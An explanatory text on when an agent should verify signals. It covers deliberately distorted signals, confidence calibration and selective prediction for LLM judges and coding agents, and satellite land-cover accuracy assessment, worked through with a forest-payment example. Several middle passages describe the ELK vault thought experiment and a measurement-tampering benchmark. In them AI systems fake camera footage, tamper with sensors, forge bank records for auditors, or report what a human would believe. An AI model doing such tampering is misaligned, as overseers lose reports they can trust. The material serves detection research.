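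An agent can look for shared errors by tracing where each signal comes from. Ten news articles that repeat one agency report are one source, and two tools that query the same database will return the same mistake. The agent can also compare the signals' errors on past cases where it knows the truth. If the satellite wrongly flags 5% of intact parcels and the drone wrongly reports clearing on 10%, independent errors would coincide on about 50 of 10,000 intact parcels. If they coincide on 400, the two signals share a cause of error. The next check should be one that fails for different reasons, such as radar if the problem is cloud, or an inspector on the ground if intact parcels look cleared from above.

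### Signals that somebody has reason to distort

The forest agent's error rates date from before anyone had a reason to hide clearings from the satellite. Once payments depend on the images, owners may learn to clear in patches too small for the classifier to detect. If the classifier now misses a quarter of the clearings it used to catch, its sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. A visit to an unflagged parcel is then worth 447 euros, more than it costs, although the images look as reassuring as before. To judge this risk, the agent can ask who would gain from a false reading and whether they could produce one. It can then choose a check that they could not predict or interfere with, and remeasure the signal's error rates using reference data from after the payments began.

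A search for good results can make a signal misleading even if nobody intends to deceive. Suppose a program searches a million plans for guarding a diamond and accepts any plan whose predicted camera footage is perfect. Ten of the plans keep the diamond safe, and another 30 lose it but still produce perfect footage. The footage is misleading for only 30 plans in a million, but three quarters of the plans the program accepts lose the diamond. An error rate measured on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to cases that a search selected for looking good.

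*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a thought experiment about this problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and another part searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the footage. If a thief swapped the diamond for a replica, every camera would still work properly and show what looks like the diamond on its pedestal.

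To predict the footage correctly, the system may have to work out that the swap will happen. The problem is getting it to report this. People could train a *reporter*, a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", on cases where they know the truth. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two kinds of reporter that would do equally well in that training. A *direct translator* answers from what the system has worked out about the vault, while a *human simulator* answers what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, and people have no correct answers to train on in those cases.

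The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how adding more sensors could fail to expose a false signal. A system that can predict one camera may also be able to predict every hidden microphone and seismograph, and a human simulator would then answer what a person would conclude from all of them. If people run a new experiment to find out what happened, somebody may already have tampered with the instruments that record its result. If the AI system proposes the experiment, running it could itself tamper with them. The piece argues that these failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Most of them are far-fetched for an agent checking a web page or a forest, but even there, an extra sensor adds little if whoever falsified the first one can also reach the second.

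The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes another approach, which is to examine why the system predicts reassuring footage. The picture normally stays the same because the diamond stays where it is, but if a robber swaps in a replica between two frames, it stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The method would use cases without tampering to find the normal explanation inside the system's computations, then raise an alarm when a new prediction arises in some other way. This would be a stronger test than any comparison of readings, but the piece acknowledges that it does not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation".

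Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built an experiment around the vault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They wrote short programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" alter a digital vault, followed by three measurements: how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether their description includes the word "Diamond". In some programs, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and all three measurements still come out positive because other code has rewritten the shine reading and the description. Another of their four datasets consists of functions with test cases. In one example, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first instead, but passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

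The researchers gave language models a trusted set of examples, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and an untrusted set, in which they sometimes didn't. The task was to tell real successes from fake ones without seeing the correct answers for the untrusted set. One method trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering. It then applies the probe to cases where all the measurements agree.

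This method performed best on a dataset of stories in which an AI system has to earn a profit and may instead forge the bank records that an auditor will inspect. It was still far from perfect, and no method worked well on the faulty functions. It also relies on successful tampering leaving similar traces to failed tampering. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes cases where this doesn't hold, such as a plan that tampers successfully only if every step is exactly right and otherwise doesn't tamper.

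The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. Its models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the researchers created the tampering by hand instead of waiting for a model to learn it. In later experiments, including those by Kraishan and by Sheng and colleagues in 2026, working agents received altered tool outputs and false notices. These agents had no probe to warn them, so they had to notice the problem themselves.

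## Whether an agent's confidence can decide when to check

Under the escalation threshold, an agent should act without a check only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − c / w. The cheapest source for that chance is the agent's own confidence. Using confidence in this way rests on three premises:

- The agent has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, which tends to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong.
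- The estimate is calibrated, so about 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are right.
- The estimate stays calibrated on the cases where a check could change the decision.

A language model's confidence estimate can be nearly useless or fairly good, depending on how people obtain it. The model can state a number, or a program can read off the probability that the model gave to its own answer. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) compared such methods on a task where GPT-4 judged which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. They scored each method by its *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. On one benchmark, stated confidence scored 0.55 and the model's probabilities scored 0.64. The researchers also showed GPT-4 examples of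 five different people's preferences, asked it to judge as each of them, and averaged the results, which scored 0.72.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts decisions into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that turned out right:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |hₖ − mₖ|

Here N is the number of decisions, nₖ the number in group k, hₖ the share of that group that were right and mₖ the group's average confidence. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions. It is 95% confident in 60 of them and gets 51 (85%) of those right. It is 70% confident in the other 40 and gets 30 (75%) right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

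Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, or show whether an error changes the decision to check. If the agent checks only when its confidence is below 90%, it acts on 60 decisions that it should have checked. Its underconfidence about the other 40 does no harm, because its confidence (70%) and its accuracy (75%) are both below the threshold.

A low ECE doesn't show that confidence can pick out the cases to check. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then read each patch and estimated the chance that it worked. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the patches worked. Rescaling the estimates to fit the actual results cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But this kind of rescaling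 keeps the estimates in the same order, so it couldn't improve their AUROC, which was only 0.58. Because the estimates barely separate working patches from failing ones, most calibrated estimates have to stay fairly close to 35%, and a threshold will send nearly all the patches for review or hardly any.

### Right on average and wrong in every group

Suppose the forest programme covers 1,000 parcels in a clear region and 1,000 in a cloudy one, where the satellite catches only half of the clearings. The satellite leaves 1,780 parcels unflagged, of which 70 have been cleared. An agent that ignores the weather is 96.1% confident that each unflagged parcel is intact. It is right 96.1% of the time across the whole programme, so its ECE is zero.

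But it is wrong about both regions, since the true figure is 97.7% in the clear region and 94.5% in the cloudy one. The threshold for paying without a visit is 96%, so the agent pays for every unflagged parcel, even though visits in the cloudy region would be worth their cost.

The remedy is to measure calibration separately in each group. *Multicalibration* requires calibration in many overlapping groups at once. Measuring by group takes reference data from every group, and someone has to suspect that cloud matters before looking for a difference.

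### Acting only on the confident cases

In *selective prediction*, a system answers when its confidence reaches a cut-off and otherwise abstains. The share of cases it answers is its *coverage*. Raising the cut-off usually lowers both the coverage and the error rate among the answers, and a *risk–coverage curve* plots that error rate against coverage for every cut-off. The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the cases, so the confidence scores don't have to be calibrated. If the ranking is random, the curve is flat, and abstaining more often doesn't lower the error rate.

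Choosing a point on the curve requires knowing the error rate at each cut-off. Jung and colleagues estimate it from 500 comparisons that people have already judged. They start with a very strict cut-off, count how often the model disagrees with people on the cases above it, and calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate to allow for luck in the sample. They then lower the cut-off step by step as long as the bound stays within the target. If new cases come from the same source as the 500, the model has at least a 90% chance of meeting the target.

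The paper applies this to a chain of three judges. Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, judges each case first. If its confidence is below its cut-off, the case goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5 isn't confident enough. If GPT-4 isn't confident enough either, the system gives no verdict. The table shows results for a target of 85% agreement with people, over 1,000 random splits of the data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

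| Method | Comparisons judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 judges if its confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 judges above the lowest cut-off that met the target on the 500 cases | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chain of three judges, with the upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Taking confidence at face value missed the target almost every time. Setting a cut-off from labelled cases without a margin for luck met it only about half the time, because a cut-off that barely meets the target on one sample will often miss it on the next. The chain met the target while sending 17.5% of its verdicts to GPT-4. With five simulated people per judge, however, it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every comparison. With one, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 and still judged 60.9% of the comparisons.

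The guarantee is about agreement with people, who can be wrong. People also agreed less with each other on the comparisons the system declined to judge, so many of those may have had no clear answer for a stronger judge to find.

### Conformal prediction

In *conformal prediction*, the system gives a set of answers rather than one answer or none, with a guarantee that the set probably includes the right one. For example, an agent classifying parcels as forest, plantation, pasture or cropland might accept a 10% risk that the set leaves out the true class.

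1. It sets aside 99 parcels that the classifier has never seen and whose true class an inspector has established. These are the held-out set.
2. It gives each of these parcels a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true class. A high score means that the classifier thought the truth unlikely.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with n parcels and an accepted risk of α, it takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose the cut-off is 0.85.
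4. For a new parcel, it keeps every class whose score would be at most 0.85, which means every class with a probability of at least 15%.

If the classifier gives forest 92%, forest is the only remaining candidate and the agent can act. If it gives forest 60% and plantation 30%, both remain candidates and the agent orders a check.

The set will contain the true class with at least 90% probability, however poor the classifier is, though a poor classifier produces larger sets. The proof needs only one assumption, that the 99 parcels and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. The new parcel's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The assumption fails if the held-out parcels come from another region, or from before owners learned to hide clearings.

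*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) was an early use of this method with language models. In its KnowNo system, a model plans a robot's actions and conformal prediction narrows down the options. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

The 90% is an average over all parcels, including those the agent sends for a check. Suppose that of 1,000 parcels, 500 get a single class and 100 get a set without the true class. If all 100 are among the 500, the agent is wrong on 20% of the parcels on which it acts. Confident errors tend to produce this pattern, because the classifier rules out every class except a wrong one. Jung and colleagues' guarantee covers only the verdicts that the judges give, so it is better suited to the choice between acting and checking.

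### When conditions change

Both guarantees no longer hold when new cases differ from the labelled ones, though some differences do little harm. Jung and colleagues also set their cut-offs on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another. The system still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, but it judged fewer comparisons, 72% of them at a target of 80% agreement and only 32% at a target of 90%. The change was mild, since people were still comparing chatbot answers on the same site.

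A change in how common something is can ruin calibration without anyone noticing. In a worked example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), such a change raises the expected calibration error from 0.01 to 0.15 while accuracy drops only modestly, so a team that monitors accuracy alone could miss it. If the agent knows the new rate, it can correct each estimate by multiplying its odds by the new prior odds and dividing by the old ones. For example, suppose 10% of parcels have been cleared, and a satellite flag puts the odds that a parcel is one of them at 16 to 9, or 64%. If the share of cleared parcels falls to 1%, the prior odds fall from 1/9 to 1/99, so the agent divides its odds by 11 and its estimate drops to 14%. The agent has to get the new rate from reference data because it can't work it out from its own confidence.

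Other changes are harder to correct. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests a calibration method on languages and subjects other than those it was fitted to. The main version remained better calibrated than the model's raw probabilities, with an ECE of 0.08 against 0.14 when the language changed. Another version was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the raw probabilities when applied to a different kind of mathematics problem.

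Even if an agent's confidence scores are miscalibrated, it can use them to decide which cases to check first, as long as its wrong answers tend to get lower scores than its correct ones. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), the AUROC of the model's confidence fell to about 0.5, roughly chance level, on biomedical questions much harder than the earlier ones. Rescaling the scores cannot fix this because it keeps them in the same order.

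### Errors that come with confidence

An agent bases its confidence on the signals it has. If a signal would look the same whether or not the claim were true, as with the outdated military label on the school in Minab, the agent will be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Better calibration on ordinary cases doesn't reveal such an error, because nothing in the agent's input distinguishes it from a correct judgement.

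Models also often answer when they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that rewards a model for recognising gaps in its knowledge. For the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis) reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

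These rates cover only the questions a model didn't get right. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so an 11% rate on the remaining 42% means that it got about 5% of all questions wrong. A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy, at 79%, but its net score of 67 implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it didn't get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

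The rate measures whether a model guesses, and a model can guess while unsure. Some of these models may have had a usable estimate of their chance of being right and answered anyway. But that estimate doesn't help an agent decide when to check unless something outside the model reads it and acts on it.

### Confidence over many steps

An agent that takes many steps needs to know whether the whole task will succeed, and calibration at each step isn't enough to determine this. Suppose an agent is 95% confident in each of ten steps and is calibrated, so each step is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten steps are right in about 60% of runs. If the errors always occur together, so that one run in twenty goes wrong at every step, all ten are right in 95% of runs.

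Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that errors in real runs depend on each other. Across four models and runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages of a run also hid overconfidence late in the run.

An agent's confidence doesn't necessarily become more accurate as it gathers evidence about a task. Kaddour and colleagues asked for confidence estimates at three points during the coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at halfway and 17% at three quarters. It fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs, so a rule that called a person whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted both. Before the work began, the three models they tested predicted the same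 outcome on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right. Asking a second model would usually have confirmed the first model's mistake.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether the patch was correct reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence estimates fell by similar amounts for working and broken patches. Claude's fell more for broken patches, although with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

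Research agents gave better confidence estimates, but only at the end of a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer difficult questions by searching the web and state their confidence at every step. At the last step, the average AUROC was 0.85. Halfway through, no signal, including stated confidence, exceeded 0.60. The agents often switched to a new line of search, on average 8.5 times per run on one benchmark, so their early confidence referred to a line they later abandoned. Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their tests than intervening earlier.

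The gap between 0.85 for research and 0.58 or less for finished patches may come from what the agents could observe. A research agent can find a page that meets every condition in the question. The agents that reviewed patches could read the code but not run it, so they could not check a patch directly with tests, and their confidence rested on whether it looked right.

### What confidence can decide alone

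Confidence is most useful for choosing which cases to check first. If the forest programme can afford only 50 visits, the agent can rank parcels by the expected loss from a wrong decision and send the inspector to the top 50. The ranking only has to be better than chance. Low confidence is also a reasonable trigger for an extra check, because an unnecessary check wastes at most its own price, while a wrongful payment made with too much confidence can cost the full 10,000 euros.

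An agent's confidence alone can't justify skipping a check. The agent also needs externally verified outcomes, gathered under the conditions it works in, that show how often it is right at that level of confidence. The mapping community likewise doesn't accept a classifier's own uncertainty as an assessment of a map's accuracy.

The agent may need a lot of outside data. Suppose the forest agent wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 4% of unflagged parcels are cleared, so that it can stop visiting them. Even if it finds no clearing, it needs to visit 74 randomly chosen unflagged parcels, because 0.96⁷⁴ is just under 0.05. Those visits cost 29,600 euros. If 2.3% of unflagged parcels are actually cleared, there is only an 18% chance that all 74 are intact, so the agent will usually need more visits. It also needs new visits when the programme expands into a cloudier region.

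## How satellite maps are checked against reference data

Producers of satellite maps have needed outside reference data for decades. A classifier can label every pixel of a continent with little extra work, but finding out what is at one spot takes a trained person with better images, or a visit to the site. The EU's Copernicus programme has published a global land-cover map with more than ten billion pixels, each 100 metres wide. To test it, 30 regional experts worked out the true land cover at 21,752 sites, according to Tyukavina and colleagues.

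So few sites can't correct the map pixel by pixel, but they can show how often it is wrong and in which direction.

### What counts as a tested map

Current practice follows the protocol by Tyukavina and colleagues (version 1.1, November 2025). A working group of the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, through which space agencies coordinate their work, has endorsed the protocol. It draws heavily on *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change*, a 2014 guide by Olofsson, Foody and colleagues.

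Tyukavina and colleagues consider a map without an accuracy assessment "just a prototype or an untested hypothesis". They advise producers to plan the assessment before mapping and to reserve at least 30% of the total budget for it. That figure is a rule of thumb, and the best share depends on how people will use the map, as in the forest example, where knowing the satellite's sensitivity was worth 69,000 euros per 1,000 parcels.

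The committee distinguishes four stages of validation:

- **Stage 1:** The producer compares the map with a small set of reference data, which may leave out some regions or years.
- **Stage 2:** The reference data come from a probability sample, usually of more than 30 locations, and cover the whole mapped period. The producer publishes the method and results in a peer-reviewed journal.
- **Stage 3:** The assessment also follows the community's agreed good practices and gives a margin of error for each accuracy figure.
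- **Stage 4:** The producer repeats the assessment whenever the map changes.

A map doesn't have to pass through the stages in order. The protocol recommends stage 3 for new global maps and stage 4 for maps that producers keep updating. Stage 4 is still uncommon, largely because of a lack of funding, and producers publish many global maps without testing them rigorously. Tyukavina and colleagues warn that AI could make this worse, because it speeds up map production but doesn't supply the reference data needed to check the maps.

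The protocol also separates accuracy from *algorithm uncertainty*, which is how much a classifier's results vary from one training run to the next. Suppose the people who labelled the training images mistook oil palm plantations for forest. Ten retrained versions of the classifier would then give nearly identical results, with plantations labelled as forest. Testing them on held-back training images wouldn't expose the error, because those images have the same wrong labels. The protocol therefore requires reference labels that are independent of the training data. The people who assign them shouldn't know what the map shows at each location, and ideally they belong to a different organisation from the mapmakers.

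An assessment has three parts. The *sampling design* determines where to look, the *response design* determines how to decide what is there, and the *analysis* turns the comparisons between the map and the reference data into estimates.

### Where to look

The locations should form a *probability sample*, in which every place on the map has a known, non-zero chance of selection. If inspectors visit only sites near roads, they can't find the map's errors in remote forest, however many sites they visit. Likewise, if they check only flagged parcels, they can't find the clearings that the satellite missed.

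People often ask what percentage of a map they need to check, but precision depends almost entirely on the number of locations. For a simple random sample, the number needed is about

n = z² p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected accuracy, d the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the map is about 90% accurate and the margin is two percentage points, n is 864, for a province or a continent.

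Rare classes need much larger samples. To estimate a class's area with a standard error of one tenth of that area, an assessor needs 100 locations if the class covers half the region, but 3,233 if it covers 3%. Deforestation is usually rare, so assessors divide the region into *strata*, often using the map's own classes, and sample the rare ones more densely. They then weight each location by how much land it represents. Using the map this way doesn't bias the estimate, but a poor map widens the margins of error.

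Assessors can also save on travel by choosing locations in clusters, but neighbouring locations tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. Olofsson and colleagues cite a finding by Gallego (2012) that, for estimating land cover in Europe, a block of 10 by 10 kilometres gave no more information than 25 points scattered at random.

### How to decide what is there

Reference labels have to be more accurate than the map's labels. An assessor can get them from better data, such as sharper images or field surveys, or by using a better method on the same data. For example, a classifier might label millions of pixels from Landsat, a series of American satellites with an archive going back to 1972. A person who examines several years of Landsat images for a few hundred of the same locations can usually label those locations more accurately.

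The assessor also has to apply the map's definitions, because two people can read an image correctly and still disagree about a site if they define forest differently. If a timber company fells a stand and will replant it, the land is still forest under a definition based on land use, but it counts as forest loss under one based on tree cover. Some definitions also set a minimum area. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization uses half a hectare, so a 30-metre pixel full of trees is forest only if it belongs to a patch of at least six such pixels.

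A field visit is often the best way to get a reference label for the present state of the land, but it is less useful for dating a past change. Suppose a payment contract began in January 2025 and an inspector finds old stumps in the middle of 2026. The inspector can tell that somebody felled the trees, but perhaps not whether this happened before the contract began. Dated images from before and after that January could settle the question. Olofsson and colleagues give the example of a forest fire in Canada's Yukon, where a Landsat image from 3 August 2010 shows the smoke and another from 20 September shows the burned forest. They expect field visits to help more with slow changes than with sudden ones like this.

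Field visits have another disadvantage for studying change. An inspector would have to visit the land before anyone knew where it would change, then return afterward. Archived images already cover both dates.

### The error matrix

The analysis starts from an *error matrix*, a table that compares the map's labels with the reference labels. The earlier table of 1,000 forest parcels is one example, with 80 cleared parcels flagged, 20 missed, 45 intact parcels flagged by mistake and 855 correctly left alone. Three measures summarise it:

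- *User's accuracy* is the share of a mapped class that really belongs to it. It is 64% for flagged parcels and 97.7% for parcels without a flag, the same figures that Bayes' rule gave earlier.
- *Producer's accuracy* is the share of a real class that the map finds. For cleared parcels it is the satellite's sensitivity, 80%.
- *Overall accuracy* is the share of all land with the right label, here 935 / 1,000, or 93.5%.

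Overall accuracy can be high even when producer's accuracy is low. A classifier that never flagged anything would label 90% of these parcels correctly but find none of the clearing.

The matrix also shows why counting pixels is a poor way to measure area. The satellite flags 125 parcels, but owners have cleared only 100. The count is too high because the 45 false alarms outnumber the 20 misses, and it would be right only if the two were equal in number. The protocol therefore requires area estimates to come from the reference labels in the sample. Using the map to define the strata can still make those estimates more precise.

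### A worked example

Olofsson and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure with a hypothetical map of forest change from 2000 to 2010. It covers 900,000 hectares in 30-metre Landsat pixels and has four classes: deforestation, forest gain, stable forest and stable non-forest. The assessors first look over the map and correct obvious errors.

They then choose a sample size that should give overall accuracy a standard error of 0.01. This requires guesses about the map's quality, so they assume user's accuracies of 0.70 for deforestation, 0.60 for forest gain, 0.90 for stable forest and 0.95 for stable non-forest. If Wᵢ is the share of the map in class i and Uᵢ its assumed user's accuracy, the sample size is

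n = (Σᵢ Wᵢ √(Uᵢ(1 − Uᵢ)) / 0.01)² ≈ 641

Dividing these 641 pixels in proportion to area would put only 13 in deforestation and 10 in forest gain. Dividing them equally would leave too few in the large stable classes. As a compromise, each change class gets 75, and the stable classes share the rest roughly in proportion to their areas. After rounding, the sample has 640 pixels:

| Class on the map | Mapped area (ha) | Pixels sampled | Really deforestation | Really forest gain | Really stable forest | Really stable non-forest |
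|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation | 18,000 | 75 | 66 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Forest gain | 13,500 | 75 | 0 | 55 | 8 | 12 |
| Stable forest | 288,000 | 165 | 1 | 0 | 153 | 11 |
| Stable non-forest | 580,500 | 325 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 313 |

The user's accuracy for deforestation is 66 / 75, or 0.88. Weighting the user's accuracy of each class by that class's share of the map gives an overall accuracy of 0.95.

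The sample contains 69 deforested pixels, and the map labelled 66 of them correctly. It would be a mistake to conclude that the map finds 96% of deforestation, because the pixels represent very different amounts of land. Each one sampled from mapped deforestation stands for 18,000 / 75 = 240 hectares. Each one from stable forest stands for about 1,745 hectares, and each one from stable non-forest for about 1,786. The estimated area of deforestation is therefore

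66 × 240 + 1 × 1,745 + 2 × 1,786 ≈ 21,158 hectares

The map correctly shows 15,840 of these hectares, so its producer's accuracy for deforestation is 15,840 / 21,158, or 0.75. It missed about a quarter of the deforestation even though its overall accuracy is 95%.

The standard error of the estimated area is

A × √(Σᵢ Wᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (nᵢ − 1))

where A is the total area, nᵢ the number of pixels sampled in class i, and pᵢ the share of them that are really deforestation. This comes to about 3,142 hectares. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of 21,158 ± 6,158 hectares, or roughly 15,000 to 27,300. The 18,000 hectares on the map are inside that range, so the sample doesn't prove that the map shows too little deforestation. The producer's accuracy is just as uncertain, at 0.75 ± 0.21.

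Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the three deforested pixels that the map missed. Even if the assessors checked every pixel of mapped deforestation, the margin would shrink only from 6,158 to about 6,012 hectares. They would learn more by sampling more of the land mapped as stable. Missed clearings tend to lie along the edges of mapped ones, so Tyukavina and colleagues suggest treating a narrow strip around the mapped clearings as a separate stratum and sampling it more densely.

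### Errors in the reference data

The calculation above treats every reference label as correct. If one of the two missed clearings in stable non-forest were an interpreter's mistake, the estimate would fall by 1,786 hectares, or more than 8%.

The geographer Giles Foody has calculated how such errors distort an assessment. In one of his examples, which Tyukavina and colleagues report, a class covers 20% of a region. The map is right 90% of the time and the reference labels 95% of the time, both inside and outside the class, and their errors are independent. The reference labels then put the area of the class at

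0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 23%

The map really finds 90% of the class, but its producer's accuracy appears to be only

(0.2 × 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05) / 0.23 ≈ 76%

When an interpreter mislabels a reference site that the map has right, the comparison counts it as a map error. Interpreters' mistakes distort the results most for rare classes, because even a low error rate on the rest of the land produces many false cases of the rare class. In an extreme example from Foody, a class that covers 0.5% of the land appears to cover 20.3% when the reference labels are 80% accurate.

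The forest agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it measures the satellite's error rates using inspectors who misjudge 5% of cleared parcels and 5% of intact ones, but assumes the inspectors are always right. The clearing rate will appear to be 14% instead of 10%, and the satellite's sensitivity will appear to be 56% instead of 80%. The agent will conclude that 7.1% of unflagged parcels are cleared and that a visit to one is worth 706 euros. A visit by one of these inspectors is actually worth 22 euros, so if visits cost 400 euros each, the agent will waste money on every one.

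If the agent knows how often its inspectors are wrong, it can correct the clearing rate:

(0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 10%

It can correct the satellite's sensitivity in a similar way, but only if the inspectors' errors are independent of the satellite's.

Shared errors usually make a map look better than it is. Suppose interpreters working from images overlook half of the 20 clearings that the satellite missed, but make no other mistakes. They count 90 cleared parcels, of which the satellite flagged 80, so its sensitivity appears to be 89% instead of 80%. Shared errors can also make a less accurate map rank above a more accurate one. Radoux and Bogaert (2020) simulated maps with overall accuracies from 80% to 93%, and sets of reference data that each shared errors with one of the maps. The map with the matching errors ranked first under every set, even when another map was up to 13 percentage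 points more accurate.

Expert interpreters disagree often enough to matter in practice. Pengra and colleagues (2020) found 88% overall agreement between interpreters. Agreement was 94% for water but only 46% for disturbed land, which is closer to what a forest programme needs to identify. Many assessment teams now have at least two people label each location independently and then discuss any differences. This can remove careless mistakes, but not a misunderstanding that all the interpreters share.

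Collecting more reference labels of the same quality doesn't remove the bias caused by labeling errors. It only narrows the margin of error around a biased estimate. In a comparison by Radoux and Bogaert, 100 reference sites with 99% accurate labels gave a better estimate of a map's overall accuracy than 10,000 sites with 95% accurate labels. An assessor with a fixed budget should therefore make sure the labels are good before paying for more of them.

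### Why a good global map can fail locally

A map's global accuracy figure can be wrong for any one region, just as the forest agent's average confidence was wrong for both the clear and the cloudy region. Accuracy varies with cloud cover, the angle of the satellite's view and the landscape. Large uniform fields, for example, are easier to classify than a patchwork of trees, crops and pasture.

Lamarche and colleagues (2017) compared global water maps and found that every map had an overall accuracy between 98% and 100%. In the areas most prone to error, mainly shorelines and river banks, accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%. The overall figures are high because most of the world is plainly land or plainly open water, which any of the maps could identify correctly. The lower figures are more relevant to somebody who needs to know where a lake ends.

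A global sample usually has too few sites to reveal a local problem. The Copernicus map's sample has 21,752 sites, or about one for every 6,000 to 7,000 square kilometres of land, so a small province might contain one site or none. Tyukavina and colleagues advise users to run a standard assessment of their own region, starting with any existing sites there and adding more until the margin of error is small enough.

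Assessing a map's accuracy locally can be expensive, because a small region needs about as many sites as a large one. If a map is about 90% accurate, an assessor needs 139 randomly chosen sites to measure its accuracy to within five percentage points. Assessing 50 provinces separately takes almost 7,000 sites. A user who can't afford a local assessment can still use the map, but shouldn't use the global error rates in calculations about local field visits.

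### Alerts and patrols

Some systems issue alerts as new images arrive, so that people can respond while the clearing is still going on. For these systems, Tyukavina and colleagues recommend measuring delay as well as accuracy. Even an accurate alert can't help the police stop loggers who have already left. A slightly misplaced alert can still be useful if it brings a patrol close enough to see the clearing.

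The delay has two parts. *Observation lag* is the time until a satellite gets a usable view of the change, and *algorithm lag* is the time from then until the system issues the alert. Suppose the last clear image of intact forest is from 1 March, cloud hides the area until an image from 21 March shows a clearing, and the alert goes out on 25 March. Nobody knows when the felling began, so assessors can use the midpoint, 11 March. This gives an observation lag of 10 days and an algorithm lag of 4 days, although the true total could be anything from 4 to 24 days.

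Many systems reduce false alarms by waiting for a second or third image before they confirm an alert, and some withdraw alerts that later images contradict. The accuracy of the alert map therefore changes from day to day. The protocol recommends assessing all the alerts from a longer period, such as a year, instead of the map from a single date.

Tyukavina and colleagues suggest that maps with few false alarms are more useful for enforcement because patrols waste less effort. But avoiding false alarms can mean waiting longer. Suppose a patrol costs 400 euros and can stop any clearing it finds. An alert has a 50% chance of being right, and an image due in ten days will show whether it is. Sending the patrol at once wastes 200 euros on average. Waiting avoids this waste but carries a 50% chance of allowing ten more days of clearing, so it is better only if a day of clearing does less than 40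 euros of damage.

An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it. Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021) studied this step in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring in the Peruvian Amazon*. They randomly assigned about half of 76 Indigenous communities to a monitoring programme that trained and paid local people to patrol the forest and gave them monthly satellite alerts to investigate.

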